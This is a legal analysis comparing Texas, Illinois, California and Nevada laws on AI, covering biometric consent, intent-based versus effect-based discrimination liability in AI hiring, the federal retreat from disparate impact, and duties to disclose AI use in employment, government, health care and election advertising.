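### Changes to the older biometric law

TRAIGA amends an older law, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI), which bars companies from capturing identifiers such as facial geometry for a commercial purpose unless they inform the person and get consent. Smalley reports that Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay a record $1.4 billion to settle the state's claims that it had used facial recognition without users' consent. Texas had sued Google in 2022 over facial geometry and voiceprints, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy*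 (2025).

TRAIGA tightens CUBI in one respect. A company may not infer consent just because a picture is online, so it cannot rely on a photograph in a friend's public album to capture a woman's facial geometry. The Senate committee added an exception for pictures that people made public themselves. A company that collects posted selfies can argue that posting them amounted to consent, although the act does not say so explicitly.

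The other changes loosen CUBI, chiefly by exempting AI training. The House committee's version denied the exemption to companies that trained a system to identify specific individuals. Under the enacted text, a company loses it only if "a system is used or deployed" for that purpose. A company can therefore apparently train a facial recognition model on people without their consent, which it needs only once the model is used to identify someone. The act does not specify whose use counts, so a customer might end the developer's exemption without the developer knowing.

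The Senate committee's exemption for security and fraud prevention may matter more in daily life. It also covers AI for detecting or investigating "any other illegal activity," so a shop could presumably scan every customer's face for known shoplifters without asking permission. The House committee's version had no such exemption.

TRAIGA also provides that any violation of CUBI is a violation of section 552.054. A CUBI violation requires a commercial purpose but no intent to harm, so a company might violate TRAIGA through carelessness. The company could argue that this provision should apply only to government, like the rest of section 552.054, but its wording contains no such limit.

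### Whether a ban on bad purposes is enough

The main objection to TRAIGA is that most harm from AI is accidental, so a law based on intent won't cover it. Babwah Brennen made a related point in calling the rewritten bill "a far more minimalist approach" to AI safety.

The legislature's explanation of the bill supports the claim that accidents are a large part of the problem. The House analysis and the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) both justify the bill by citing AI systems that "may inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistaken decisions. But TRAIGA's bans do very little about inadvertent harm. Supporters quoted in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) hoped the bill would prevent racial profiling, but a police department whose software singled out Black drivers by accident would not violate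 it. However, neither analysis measures how common accidental harm is, and people cause some serious harms on purpose, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes.

Texas can pursue a company whose product harms people unintentionally, as its suit against OpenAI shows, so the objection goes too far if it implies that accidental harm is legal there. But the deceptive practices law applies only when a company presents its product in a misleading way, so a company that made no safety promises would be harder to sue, even if its chatbot were more dangerous.

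The abandoned bill, HB 1709, would also have left some of TRAIGA's problems unsolved. It would have required reasonable care against discrimination in important decisions, but it contained no general duty to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide, and it banned manipulation only through subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. By dropping the bill, Texas mainly gave up protection against accidental discrimination and the assessments that might have revealed it.

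Supporters reply that TRAIGA punishes bad actors without burdening ordinary developers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* praises the bill for providing regulatory certainty and protection against expensive lawsuits. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, told The Texas Tribune that the bill addressed "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios."

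They are mostly right about the burden. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* found very few requirements for private companies in HB 149, and an honest developer does not have to test or document anything to avoid having a forbidden purpose. Still, the rewrite helped large companies more than small ones. HB 1709 would have exempted small businesses, so Capriglione spared them no duties by dropping it, and they are now subject to TRAIGA's bans. An innocent company can also face an investigation, because the state often cannot tell what a company intended until it has seen internal documents. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* recounts that the group urged legislators to vote against even this version unless they amended it substantially.

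The claim about bad actors is weaker. TRAIGA's bans apply to people who develop or deploy AI, and it is doubtful whether a swindler who only types requests into someone else's chatbot "deploys" it. The chatbot's developer is not liable for the swindler's misuse. A developer with an unlawful purpose can hide it or, under section 552.055, add a lawful one. That leaves people who are open about an unlawful purpose, and existing laws already cover many of them. TRAIGA adds some value by letting the state seek a court order against such people before anyone is hurt.

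Texas could have chosen a rule between these two, based on what a company knows. New Hampshire's chatbot law, for example, applies to operators who act "knowingly." If Texas banned companies from continuing to run a chatbot after learning that it encourages suicide, the ban would cover a company that ignored its own test results, without requiring every developer to write assessments. Companies might avoid testing so as not to learn of failures, but legislators could partly address this by adding the defense TRAIGA already gives companies that discover a violation through their own testing.

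## Discrimination by intent in Texas and by effect in Illinois

TRAIGA's focus on purpose matters for discrimination because software can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. Section 552.056 forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against members of a protected class in ways that state or federal law prohibits. The Texas Legislature added that a disparate impact is not enough "by itself" to prove that intent.

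Under the Illinois AI employment amendment, an employer may not use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" because they belong to a protected class. The General Assembly did not mention intent.

Both ideas come from federal employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a neutral requirement can also violate Title VII. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had little to do with the jobs. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

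Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which wants to narrow the doctrine, describes the three steps of a case in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

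### What the Texas and Illinois provisions cover

The Texas provision limits what counts as proof only "for purposes of this section," so disparate impact can still be unlawful under other laws. Title VII still applies to Texas employers, and chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code, the state's own employment discrimination law, also recognizes disparate impact. Because of the words "by itself," the attorney general could also use unequal results alongside other evidence of intent, such as a message in which a manager asks for software that will screen out older applicants.

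The outcome is less clear when an employer discovers a disparity and keeps using the tool. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" a harmful effect, not merely "in spite of" it. If a Texas court applied that test, an employer that kept a biased tool because it was cheap would not violate section 552.056. The state could argue that the savings were an excuse, especially if a fairer version cost the same.

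Section 552.056 forbids little that was legal before, because the discrimination it covers must be unlawful under some other law. It mainly gives the attorney general a new way to bring lawsuits, including against developers. Unlike the Illinois amendment, it also applies outside employment, for example to a landlord who uses AI to reject tenants of a particular religion.

The Illinois amendment covers nearly every stage of employment from recruitment to discharge, including apprenticeship selection, tenure and renewal. It therefore applies to résumé screeners and to software that scores warehouse workers' productivity and recommends whom to discipline.

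Illinois also protects groups that Title VII does not, including people with a particular marital or military status and people protected by a court order against domestic violence. An employer can usually compare results for men and women, but it seldom knows which applicants have a protective order, so it cannot easily check for every effect the amendment forbids.

Law firms quoted in *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, a page from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, note that the Illinois amendment requires no bias audits or impact assessments, although employers may need them to find out whether they are complying. New York City, by contrast, requires employers that use AI hiring tools to have them audited for bias, according to Foley's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*.

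The amendment also contains no business-necessity defense. One firm quoted by SHRM calls it "a blanket ban" on AI tools that subject people to discrimination. An employer could reasonably argue that the word "discrimination" already excludes justified practices, since Illinois courts often follow federal precedent when they interpret the Human Rights Act. Employers cannot yet be sure that this argument would succeed.

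### The ban on zip codes as a proxy

The same paragraph of the Illinois amendment forbids employers "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes." Many American neighborhoods are racially segregated, so a model can often guess an applicant's race from the address. If it learns that a company seldom hired people from certain zip codes, it can reproduce a racial pattern in hiring without any data on race. According to Pearlman, Slowik and Young, in *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers' Use of AI*, Illinois was one of the first states to expressly ban this use of zip codes.

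The ban does not cover every use of a zip code, although PPAI, a trade association for the promotional products industry, quotes Representative Abdelnasser Rashid, a co-sponsor, as saying that the law bars AI from "considering factors such as race or ZIP codes." An employer that uses zip codes to estimate commuting time is not obviously using them as a proxy for race. But if the estimate causes an AI tool to reject far more Black applicants, the employer may still violate the rule on discriminatory effects.

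It is unclear whether the ban on using zip codes as a proxy applies only when an employer uses AI. Gage and colleagues describe it as applying when the AI uses zip codes this way. However, the grammar of the provision separates the use of zip codes from the use of AI, so the ban might also cover a recruiter who discards applications by hand based on zip code. The employer could argue that the paragraph's heading, "Use of artificial intelligence," limits the ban to AI.

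The ban does not cover other proxies. A model can infer race from a street name, a school or a club membership, and an Illinois worker challenging the use of one of these would have to rely on the rule against discriminatory effects.

### California's rules on automated employment decisions

California's comparable rules took effect earlier, on October 1, 2025, as regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main law against job discrimination. The California Civil Rights Council announced their approval in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Under the rules, an automated decision system may violate the act if it harms applicants or employees on the basis of a protected characteristic. An automated puzzle game that reveals a disability may count as an unlawful medical inquiry.

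The rules apply to employers with at least five employees, including at least one in California, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, which covers much more than zip codes. The California Chamber of Commerce's *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems* adds that a tool's developer might be directly liable, because an earlier California case made outside companies liable when they perform employment tasks for an employer.

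Lawyers disagree about whether the rules require bias testing. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, list testing as a requirement. CalChamber describes it as relevant evidence for a claim or a defense, which better matches the rules' wording. Skipping a test doesn't in itself break the rules, but a worker can use the omission against the employer. If the employer did test, a court may consider how good and how recent the test was, what it found and how the employer responded.

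Employers must keep the system's data and other employment records for at least four years, up from two, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Beyond Bias*. Without old scores and inputs, a rejected applicant may be unable to show what the software did. Inside Privacy reports that Illinois's withdrawn draft rules would have required three years, up from one.

### One screening tool in three states

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for customer service jobs, and an AI screening tool passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's.

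US employment lawyers compare this ratio with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under that rule, a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. For the ratio to reach 80%, at least 40 women would have had to pass.

The rule does not account for chance, so lawyers usually add a statistical test. If the tool were equally likely to pass men and women, a gap this large in either direction would occur in only about 1 in 250 such applicant pools. If it had passed 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap.

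Suppose also that the tool lowered applicants' scores for gaps in their employment history, and that nobody at the company knew it did. More of the women than the men had gaps because they had taken time off to care for children.

| Law | What the other side must prove | How the employer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA | The employer intended to discriminate unlawfully | Deny the intent; cure the violation in time; show that it discovered the violation through its own testing |
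| Illinois AI amendment | The employer's AI had a discriminatory effect in a covered decision | Dispute the effect; argue that a business-necessity defense is implied |
| Illinois Civil Rights Safeguard Act, from June 1, 2027 | The employer's criteria or methods had a discriminatory effect | Prove that they are job related and consistent with business necessity |
| California employment rules | The system had a disparate impact, or the employer intended to discriminate | Prove business necessity against the first claim, or give a legitimate reason against the second; offer evidence of bias testing |

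In Texas, the attorney general would lose on these facts. The result would change if a manager had written in a message that the penalty for gaps was chosen because "women always take leave." That message would be evidence of intent, and the pass rates would support it. A rejected applicant cannot sue under TRAIGA in either case, but could bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII or the Texas Labor Code if the employer is large enough to be covered.

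In Illinois, a woman whom the tool rejected could rely on the pass rates and would not need to find such a message. The amendment does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other threshold, so both sides would probably hire statisticians. The employer might show that fewer of the women spoke Spanish, that the job required it, and that this explained most of the difference in pass rates. If the penalty for gaps remained the most likely cause, the employer would need the court to accept a defense that the amendment does not mention.

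The Civil Rights Safeguard Act, the broader amendment that Illinois enacted in July 2026, does state the business-necessity defense. The employer in this example could try to show that people with employment gaps performed worse in the same job. The applicant could reply that a short skills test would serve the business just as well. If that test passed 48 of the men and 44 of the women, a ratio of about 0.92, she would have a strong case.

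The Illinois General Assembly's new *Civil Rights Safeguard Act* is slightly harder on employers than Title VII. A worker has to show only that a less discriminatory practice could meet the employer's need, not that the employer refused to adopt it. The act also lets a worker challenge a group of practices together, which helps when several pieces of software contribute to one decision. But its defense applies to criteria or methods that are unlawful "under this Section," and it doesn't change the 2026 AI amendment. If a court read the text literally, an employer could win under the general rule and lose under the AI rule over the same tool. A court might avoid that odd result by applying the defense to both rules.

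In California, the applicant could use the same pass rates, and the employer would have to justify the penalty for employment gaps. The employer would also have to explain why nobody had noticed the problem, which would be easier if it had tested the tool on earlier applications and found no difference in pass rates than if it had never tested it. The applicant might also be able to sue the vendor, which the Illinois AI amendment does not clearly allow.

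### The case for judging AI by its effects

The argument for effect-based liability starts from the claim that a tool can be biased even if the people who built and bought it are not. The California Civil Rights Council gives the example of a hiring tool that rejects women because it copies the features of a mostly male workforce. Nobody decided to exclude women, so there is no intent to find, and often the bias is visible only in the results.

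*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three language models on more than 500 real résumés, using names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women. The models matched the résumés with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. Because the same résumé appeared under different names, qualifications could not explain the differences in results. The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These are percentages of statistical tests, so they measure how often the models were biased, not how many applicants would lose a job.

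*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, which gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Several models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. They scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but scored Black men lower. These differences changed the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points, far less than the 20-point gap in the example above.

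The two experiments found opposite effects for women, so an employer cannot assume it knows which group a tool disadvantages. Both used models from 2024 or earlier, which newer models have since surpassed, and neither tested a commercial hiring product at a real company. The experiments are good evidence that hidden bias can occur, but they don't establish how common it is in hiring today.

Human review may not remove bias from AI hiring recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. A manager who approves such recommendations may pass the bias on without being prejudiced, which is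 a problem for a law that depends on intent.

The last step in the argument is that liability for effects gives employers a reason to look for bias. Section 552.056 gives them little reason to look, because an employer that never examines its results is unlikely to have intended them.

### The case against judging AI by its effects

Opponents reply that unequal results do not prove unfairness. The experiments changed only the name on a résumé, whereas an employer's pass rates compare different people. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court warned that "innocent causes" can produce imbalances in a workforce. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group.

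Title VII requires the worker to identify the practice that caused the gap, which answers part of this objection. But a tool can cause a gap by accurately measuring a skill that the job requires. In that case, only the business-necessity defense protects the employer, so the law's fairness depends largely on how hard that defense is to prove. The objection is therefore strongest against the original Illinois AI amendment, which doesn't mention the defense.

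In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an employer can defend a practice by showing only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks are presumptively related to the job. The penalty for employment gaps would probably pass, since an employer could say that it wants people who will stay. Under the stricter 1978 guidelines, the employer would often need a study showing that the penalty helps to identify better workers. Few AI tools would fail the easier standard, because a vendor can nearly always give a plausible reason for what its software does.

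The other main objection to effect-based liability is that employers will use quotas to protect themselves. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable. The Office of Legal Counsel treats the case as proof that effect-based liability pushes employers toward decisions based on race.

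*Ricci* shows that the pressure is real, but one city's decision is weak evidence of how employers usually respond. The ruling also discourages that response, because a company that passes extra women just to reach the four-fifths level risks a suit from the men it rejects.

Before using hiring software on anyone, an employer can run it on old applications, find out that employment gaps lower women's scores and remove the penalty for everyone. New Haven lacked this option once the firefighters had taken the exam. Such a change sets no quota, but the Office of Legal Counsel might still object, because it considers even a neutral change discriminatory if the purpose is to alter a workforce's racial balance, and it cites a case that extends similar reasoning to sex. An employer would be safer if it could show that it dropped the penalty because employment gaps did not predict performance.

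Whether liability leads employers to test also depends on how the results can be used. In California, a good test is relevant to the employer's defense, while in Illinois, a bad result could become the worker's best evidence. Christlieb, Topic and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay*, advise employers to have lawyers conduct a "privileged self-audit," whose findings employers may be able to keep confidential. That may encourage testing, but it also keeps the results from workers.

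On balance, liability based on effect suits AI hiring tools better than liability based on intent, provided that employers have a real chance to justify the tools they use. Small firms have the strongest objection to it, because they may have too few employees to prove that a tool predicts performance.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While Illinois was expanding liability for discriminatory effects, the federal government was abandoning enforcement against them. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to reconsider their use of disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has since declined to investigate disparate impact charges and dropped several lawsuits or parts of them, according to Christlieb and colleagues. HR Dive reports that an EEOC administrative judge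 called the order "highly illegal" and that former officials urged employers to ignore it.

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair. It concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and pressure employers to consider race. Five days earlier, the EEOC had published an enforcement plan that called intentional discrimination a "more egregious form" of discrimination, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Disparate Impact Divergent Paths* reports.

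The four-fifths rule may soon disappear from the EEOC's regulations because the agency is moving to withdraw the guidelines that contain it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, a federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its rules on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Courts and statisticians could still use the four-fifths ratio, but employers would lose an official federal benchmark.

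The EEOC also voted 2 to 1 in July 2026 to propose ending annual workforce reports, which companies with at least 100 employees have filed since 1966. The reports count workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). They would not have exposed the screening tool in the example, because they don't record how many applicants it rejected. But they can show that a company employs few women in a type of job, which may be the first reason to examine its hiring.

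In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Illinois's Civil Rights Safeguard Act, by contrast, extends liability for discriminatory effects to arrest and conviction records, so employers that use automated background checks may have to justify them there.

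Title VII remains in force. The Justice Department's opinion does not remove private claims or claims under state law (*DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, National Law Review, 2026). Judges don't have to follow the opinion, although employers will cite it. A rejected applicant can still sue under federal law, but will often have to find a lawyer and pay for a statistical analysis without the EEOC's help.

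State agencies can take over some of that work where state law allows. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *IDHR, State Senator Adriane Johnson Announce Legislation to Strengthen Anti-Discrimination Protections* (2026) presented the Safeguard Act as a response to eroding federal protections, and Barnes & Thornburg describe similar efforts in New York and New Jersey. In Texas, section 552.056 gives the attorney general no comparable power over unintentional discrimination, so challenges to a biased hiring tool will depend mostly on older employment laws and on applicants willing to sue.

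## Telling people that AI is being used

A rejected applicant is unlikely to challenge a hiring tool that she doesn't know about. Illinois therefore paired its rule on discriminatory effects with a requirement that employers disclose their use of AI to workers. On January 1, 2026, Texas also began to require disclosure from government agencies and health care providers, and Nevada from those who make or pay for election advertising.

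### Illinois: notice of AI in employment decisions

An Illinois employer violates the state's Human Rights Act if it fails "to provide notice to an employee" that it is using AI for recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or another covered purpose. Legislators left the timing, form and detail of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights, which published proposed rules on May 15, 2026.

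The proposal required notice when AI output "influences or facilitates" a covered decision, even if the tool treated everyone fairly. The Illinois Department of Human Rights gave examples such as games that measure reaction time or personality, software that searches résumés for certain terms, and productivity scores that lead to discipline. Employers might not have expected some of its other examples, which generally required notice for using AI to aim job advertisements at particular groups or areas, or to assign shifts or tasks if the assignments affected pay or bonuses. A restaurant might assign shifts this way without thinking of it as an employment decision.

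The draft exempted uses that were "merely incidental" to a decision, but the department did not define the phrase. Seyfarth nevertheless reads the draft as covering AI output only incidental to a human decision. A manager who asked a chatbot to summarize 40 applications and then read all 40 could call the summaries incidental. But the department also listed summarizing résumés among the purposes a notice might describe, so she would have been wise to disclose that she used the chatbot.

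The table compares the duty in force with the withdrawn draft.

| | Statute in force | Withdrawn draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | "An employee" | Current and prospective employees, and their unions |
| When | Not specified | In the job posting for applicants; for current workers, every year and within 30 days of adopting a new or substantially updated tool |
| Where | Not specified | Handbook, workplace notice board, intranet or website, and job posting, as applicable |
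| Contents | That the employer is using AI for covered purposes | Also the product, its developer and vendor; the decision affected; the tool's purpose and the data it collects; the types of job; a contact person; how to request an accommodation |
| Language | Not specified | Plain language, in the languages common among the workforce, and accessible to people with disabilities |
| Records of AI use and notices | Not specified | Three years |

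The draft's 30-day rule could have caused disputes. An employer might have read it as permission to use a new disciplinary tool for 30 days before telling anyone, although another sentence forbade using AI in covered decisions without notice.

An employer using a tool to score warehouse applicants would have had to name the product and the company behind it, explain that the tool scored résumés against preset criteria, and list the kinds of data it used. The employer would not have had to reveal trade secrets. The information about accommodations could have helped an applicant whose disability slowed her down in a timed game. But the draft gave workers no right to refuse the tool, whereas Illinois's 2020 law on video interviews requires an applicant's consent before AI analyzes the recording.

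The three-year record-keeping rule covered "records of such use." The department did not explain whether that phrase meant a list of tools or every applicant's score. The scores would be far more useful to a rejected applicant. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, describes an earlier draft that would have required keeping records for four years.

The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026) invited comments on draft rules on AI in employment until June 29 and announced a public hearing for June 10. The department withdrew the rules on June 2 and canceled the hearing. It said it needed "continued collaboration with other state agencies," according to the National Law Review, but did not say which agencies or what the problem was. As of around September, it had not issued a second draft or a new timetable, according to the law firm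 Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

### What Illinois employers owe without rules

The statute requires notice, so the missing rules probably don't excuse an employer that fails to give it. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update* explains that a worker who received no notice can file a charge or eventually sue. The worker does not need to show that the tool discriminated.

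It is less clear how little notice would be enough. Read literally, the statute requires only that employees learn that the employer is using AI for a covered purpose. One accurate sentence in a handbook, such as "we use AI to help schedule shifts and decide promotions," might be enough for current workers. A general statement that the company "may use advanced technologies" probably would not be, because employees wouldn't learn from it that the company is using AI or for what purpose.

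The main uncertainty is whether the law covers job applicants. Byte Back's *Illinois passes bill to regulate use of artificial intelligence in employment settings* (2024) points out that the law does not explicitly apply to them. The argument for excluding applicants is stronger for the notice requirement than for the ban on discrimination. The Human Rights Act's provisions on pregnancy refer to a "job applicant or employee," so legislators knew how to include applicants when they wanted to. An employer could claim to comply by telling only its current employees about the software it uses to screen applicants.

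That result would be odd, since applicants rejected by the software would never see the notice. It would also fit poorly with the provision's references to recruitment and hiring, and with the Illinois Department of Human Rights' description of the law as requiring transparency in hiring. An employer that wants to be safe should include the notice in its job postings, where a sentence or two is enough.

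The withdrawn draft rules have no legal force. Epstein Becker Green calls them the best available roadmap, and following them is sensible for a large company with lawyers. But a five-person firm that plainly tells its workers and applicants what its software does hasn't broken the law merely by omitting the vendor's name.

Connecticut avoided much of this uncertainty by putting the details in its statute. According to Epstein Becker Green, employers there must tell applicants and workers a covered tool's trade name, its purpose and the categories of personal data it analyzes, starting October 1, 2027. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required broad notice from employers. The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which include a notice requirement, apply from January 1, 2027.

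### Texas: disclosure by agencies and health care providers

In Illinois, the duty depends on AI's role in a decision, and the worker may never have contact with the software. By contrast, the main duty in section 552.051 of Texas's TRAIGA applies to a "governmental agency" that makes available an AI system intended to interact with consumers. The agency must tell each consumer, before or during the interaction, that they are interacting with AI.

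A Texas city whose website has a chatbot for questions about trash collection must disclose that the chatbot is AI. A state agency that uses AI in the background to flag suspicious benefit claims does not have to disclose it, because claimants never interact with the AI. Claimants may therefore never learn that an AI flag delayed their benefits.

The Texas Legislature requires a disclosure that is clear, conspicuous and in plain language. It also forbids "dark patterns," designs that trick or steer users. An agency may make the disclosure through a link to a separate web page. A small "learn more" link at the bottom of the screen would probably not be conspicuous, but a link reading "You are chatting with AI" would inform even users who never clicked it.

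A city has to tell only consumers that they are interacting with AI, so it must tell a resident who asks its chatbot about a dog license, but not a contractor who asks about a building permit for a client. In practice, the city will show everyone the same message because the chatbot can't distinguish between them.

#### "A governmental agency" and "a person"

Subsection (b) creates the disclosure duty and names only a governmental agency. Subsection (c) provides that "a person is required to make the disclosure under Subsection (b)" even if it would be obvious to a reasonable consumer that the system is AI. On its own, subsection (c) could be read as imposing the duty on everyone, including an online shop.

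The better reading is that (c) only removes an excuse for agencies not to disclose. It refers back to the disclosure under (b), which only agencies must make. If (c) bound everyone, the legislature would have had no reason to mention agencies in (b) or to write a separate rule for health care in (f). The act's list of purposes also mentions notice about AI use "by state agencies" but not notice by businesses. The word "person" in (c) is consistent with this reading, because the general definitions that Texas applies to its codes include government agencies among persons.

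This section therefore does not require a private business outside health care to tell Texans that its chatbot is AI. A company that falsely tells customers they are talking to a human may still violate the state's deceptive trade practices law.

#### Health care

Subsection (f) applies to private businesses. If AI "is used in relation to health care service or treatment," the provider must give the disclosure to the patient or the patient's representative by the date of the first service or treatment. In an emergency, the provider may disclose as soon as reasonably possible.

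The phrase "in relation to" is broad. It clearly covers software that helps a radiologist read a scan, and it may cover a program that transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient. It might even cover an automated appointment system, although a clinic could argue that scheduling is administration, not care. The act defines health care services as those that licensed, registered or certified individuals provide, so the rule probably doesn't cover a wellness app with no such professional behind it.

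Subsection (f) also reuses the disclosure from (b), that the person "is interacting with" an AI system. This doesn't fit a patient whose scan passes through diagnostic software, because the patient isn't interacting with anything. A clinic that used those exact words could confuse patients. It would do better to say that its doctors use AI to help read scans, which serves the purpose of the rule even if it departs from the wording.

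The disclosure deadline, which is the date of the first treatment, also leaves a gap. Suppose a patient begins a year of cancer treatment in January, and the hospital starts using AI to plan the doses in June. The hospital could argue that it doesn't have to tell the patient because the deadline has passed, while the patient could argue that the June plan is a new service. Another Texas law, SB 1188 of 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

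California's AB 3030, in force since 2025, is narrower. When a health facility uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, it must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first. TRAIGA has no such exception, so a Texas doctor who edits an AI-drafted explanation of test results probably still has to disclose the AI.

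### Nevada: labels on altered election material

Nevada's AB 73 covers communications that support or oppose candidates or parties, ask for contributions to them, or discuss political or social issues with the intent to influence an election. Any that include synthetic media must carry the words "This (image/video/audio) has been manipulated." The requirement applies all year, while many states regulate AI in political advertising only during a set period near an election, as WashU Law's *Political Media* notes.

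The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 73* (2025) requires the label to stay on screen for the whole video. In an audio advertisement, a speaker must read it clearly at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than two minutes. The Nevadan describes the audio requirements as alternatives, but the statute joins them with "and."

#### What counts as synthetic media

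The definition is narrower than "AI-generated" suggests. It covers only an image or recording of a person's appearance, speech or conduct that someone has intentionally manipulated with AI to create a "realistic but false" result. The result must be one that a reasonable person would take to show a real person doing or saying something that did not happen, and it must give a fundamentally different impression from "the unaltered original version."

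This wording excludes AI pictures of places or events with no recognizable person in them, and deception with ordinary editing software. The reference to an original is a bigger problem, because a picture made by typing a request into an image generator has no unaltered original. A campaign could therefore argue that such a picture can't meet the second test. The state could answer that the comparison is with an authentic picture of the same person. A court would probably prefer the state's reading, because the campaign's would exempt many of the most convincing fakes, but the wording is awkward.

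The Nevada Independent's *With political AI images on the rise* describes several advertisements that show how the definition might apply. Reno councilman Devon Reese published AI-edited videos in which he shot down a spaceship with lasers and appeared with his face on a professional surfer's body. Nobody would believe the spaceship scene, and although the surfing is more believable, it seems unlikely to mislead a voter about anything important.

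A campaign video by congressional candidate Lydia Dominguez used AI to show Representative Susie Lee and other Democrats dressed as mobsters. The Nevada Independent concludes that Dominguez would have to disclose the AI under the new law. That is plausible if the figures look real, but she could argue that reasonable viewers would recognize a metaphor. The satire exception may not help her, because it protects people who publish synthetic media "as part of entertainment as a satire or parody," and a campaign video is not obviously entertainment.

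Under the other exceptions, streaming services, internet companies, broadcasters and producers of broadcast programs that carry the material are not liable for a missing label. The campaign, party or individual that made or paid for the communication is therefore responsible for labeling it.

#### Use in the 2026 campaign

In the clearest example from the 2026 campaign, Washoe County Republicans complied by labeling an image of Attorney General Aaron Ford, then running for governor. The image showed him scratching his head in front of closed oil refineries while California's governor, a giant in the sky, laughed above him. The Nevadan treats the label as mandatory. The label may have been only a precaution, because the image is not realistic. Adding it was safer for the party than testing the definition in court.

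Nevada's enacted bill includes no fine for a campaign that leaves the label off, but it sits in the state's chapter on campaign practices, which contains a general civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Accounts of the penalty differ, and both have some basis. Riley Sutton, a Democratic strategist, told The Nevada Independent that the law had "very little teeth" and no financial penalty, while The Nevadan reports a penalty of $10,000.

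Nevada's bill, as introduced, would have required campaigns to file copies of certain communications with the secretary of state. Legislators dropped that requirement, which might have made violations easier to find. Without those copies, enforcement depends on somebody noticing a fake and working out who made it. Sutton predicted that operatives would post from anonymous accounts.

An earlier Nevada case supports that prediction. After the 2024 elections, Government Technology reported that a candidate had sued a primary opponent, David Flippo, over a website that allegedly hosted a fake recording of him. Flippo denied involvement. A labeling rule does little in such a dispute because the main question is who made the recording, and someone willing to fabricate it would be unlikely to label it.

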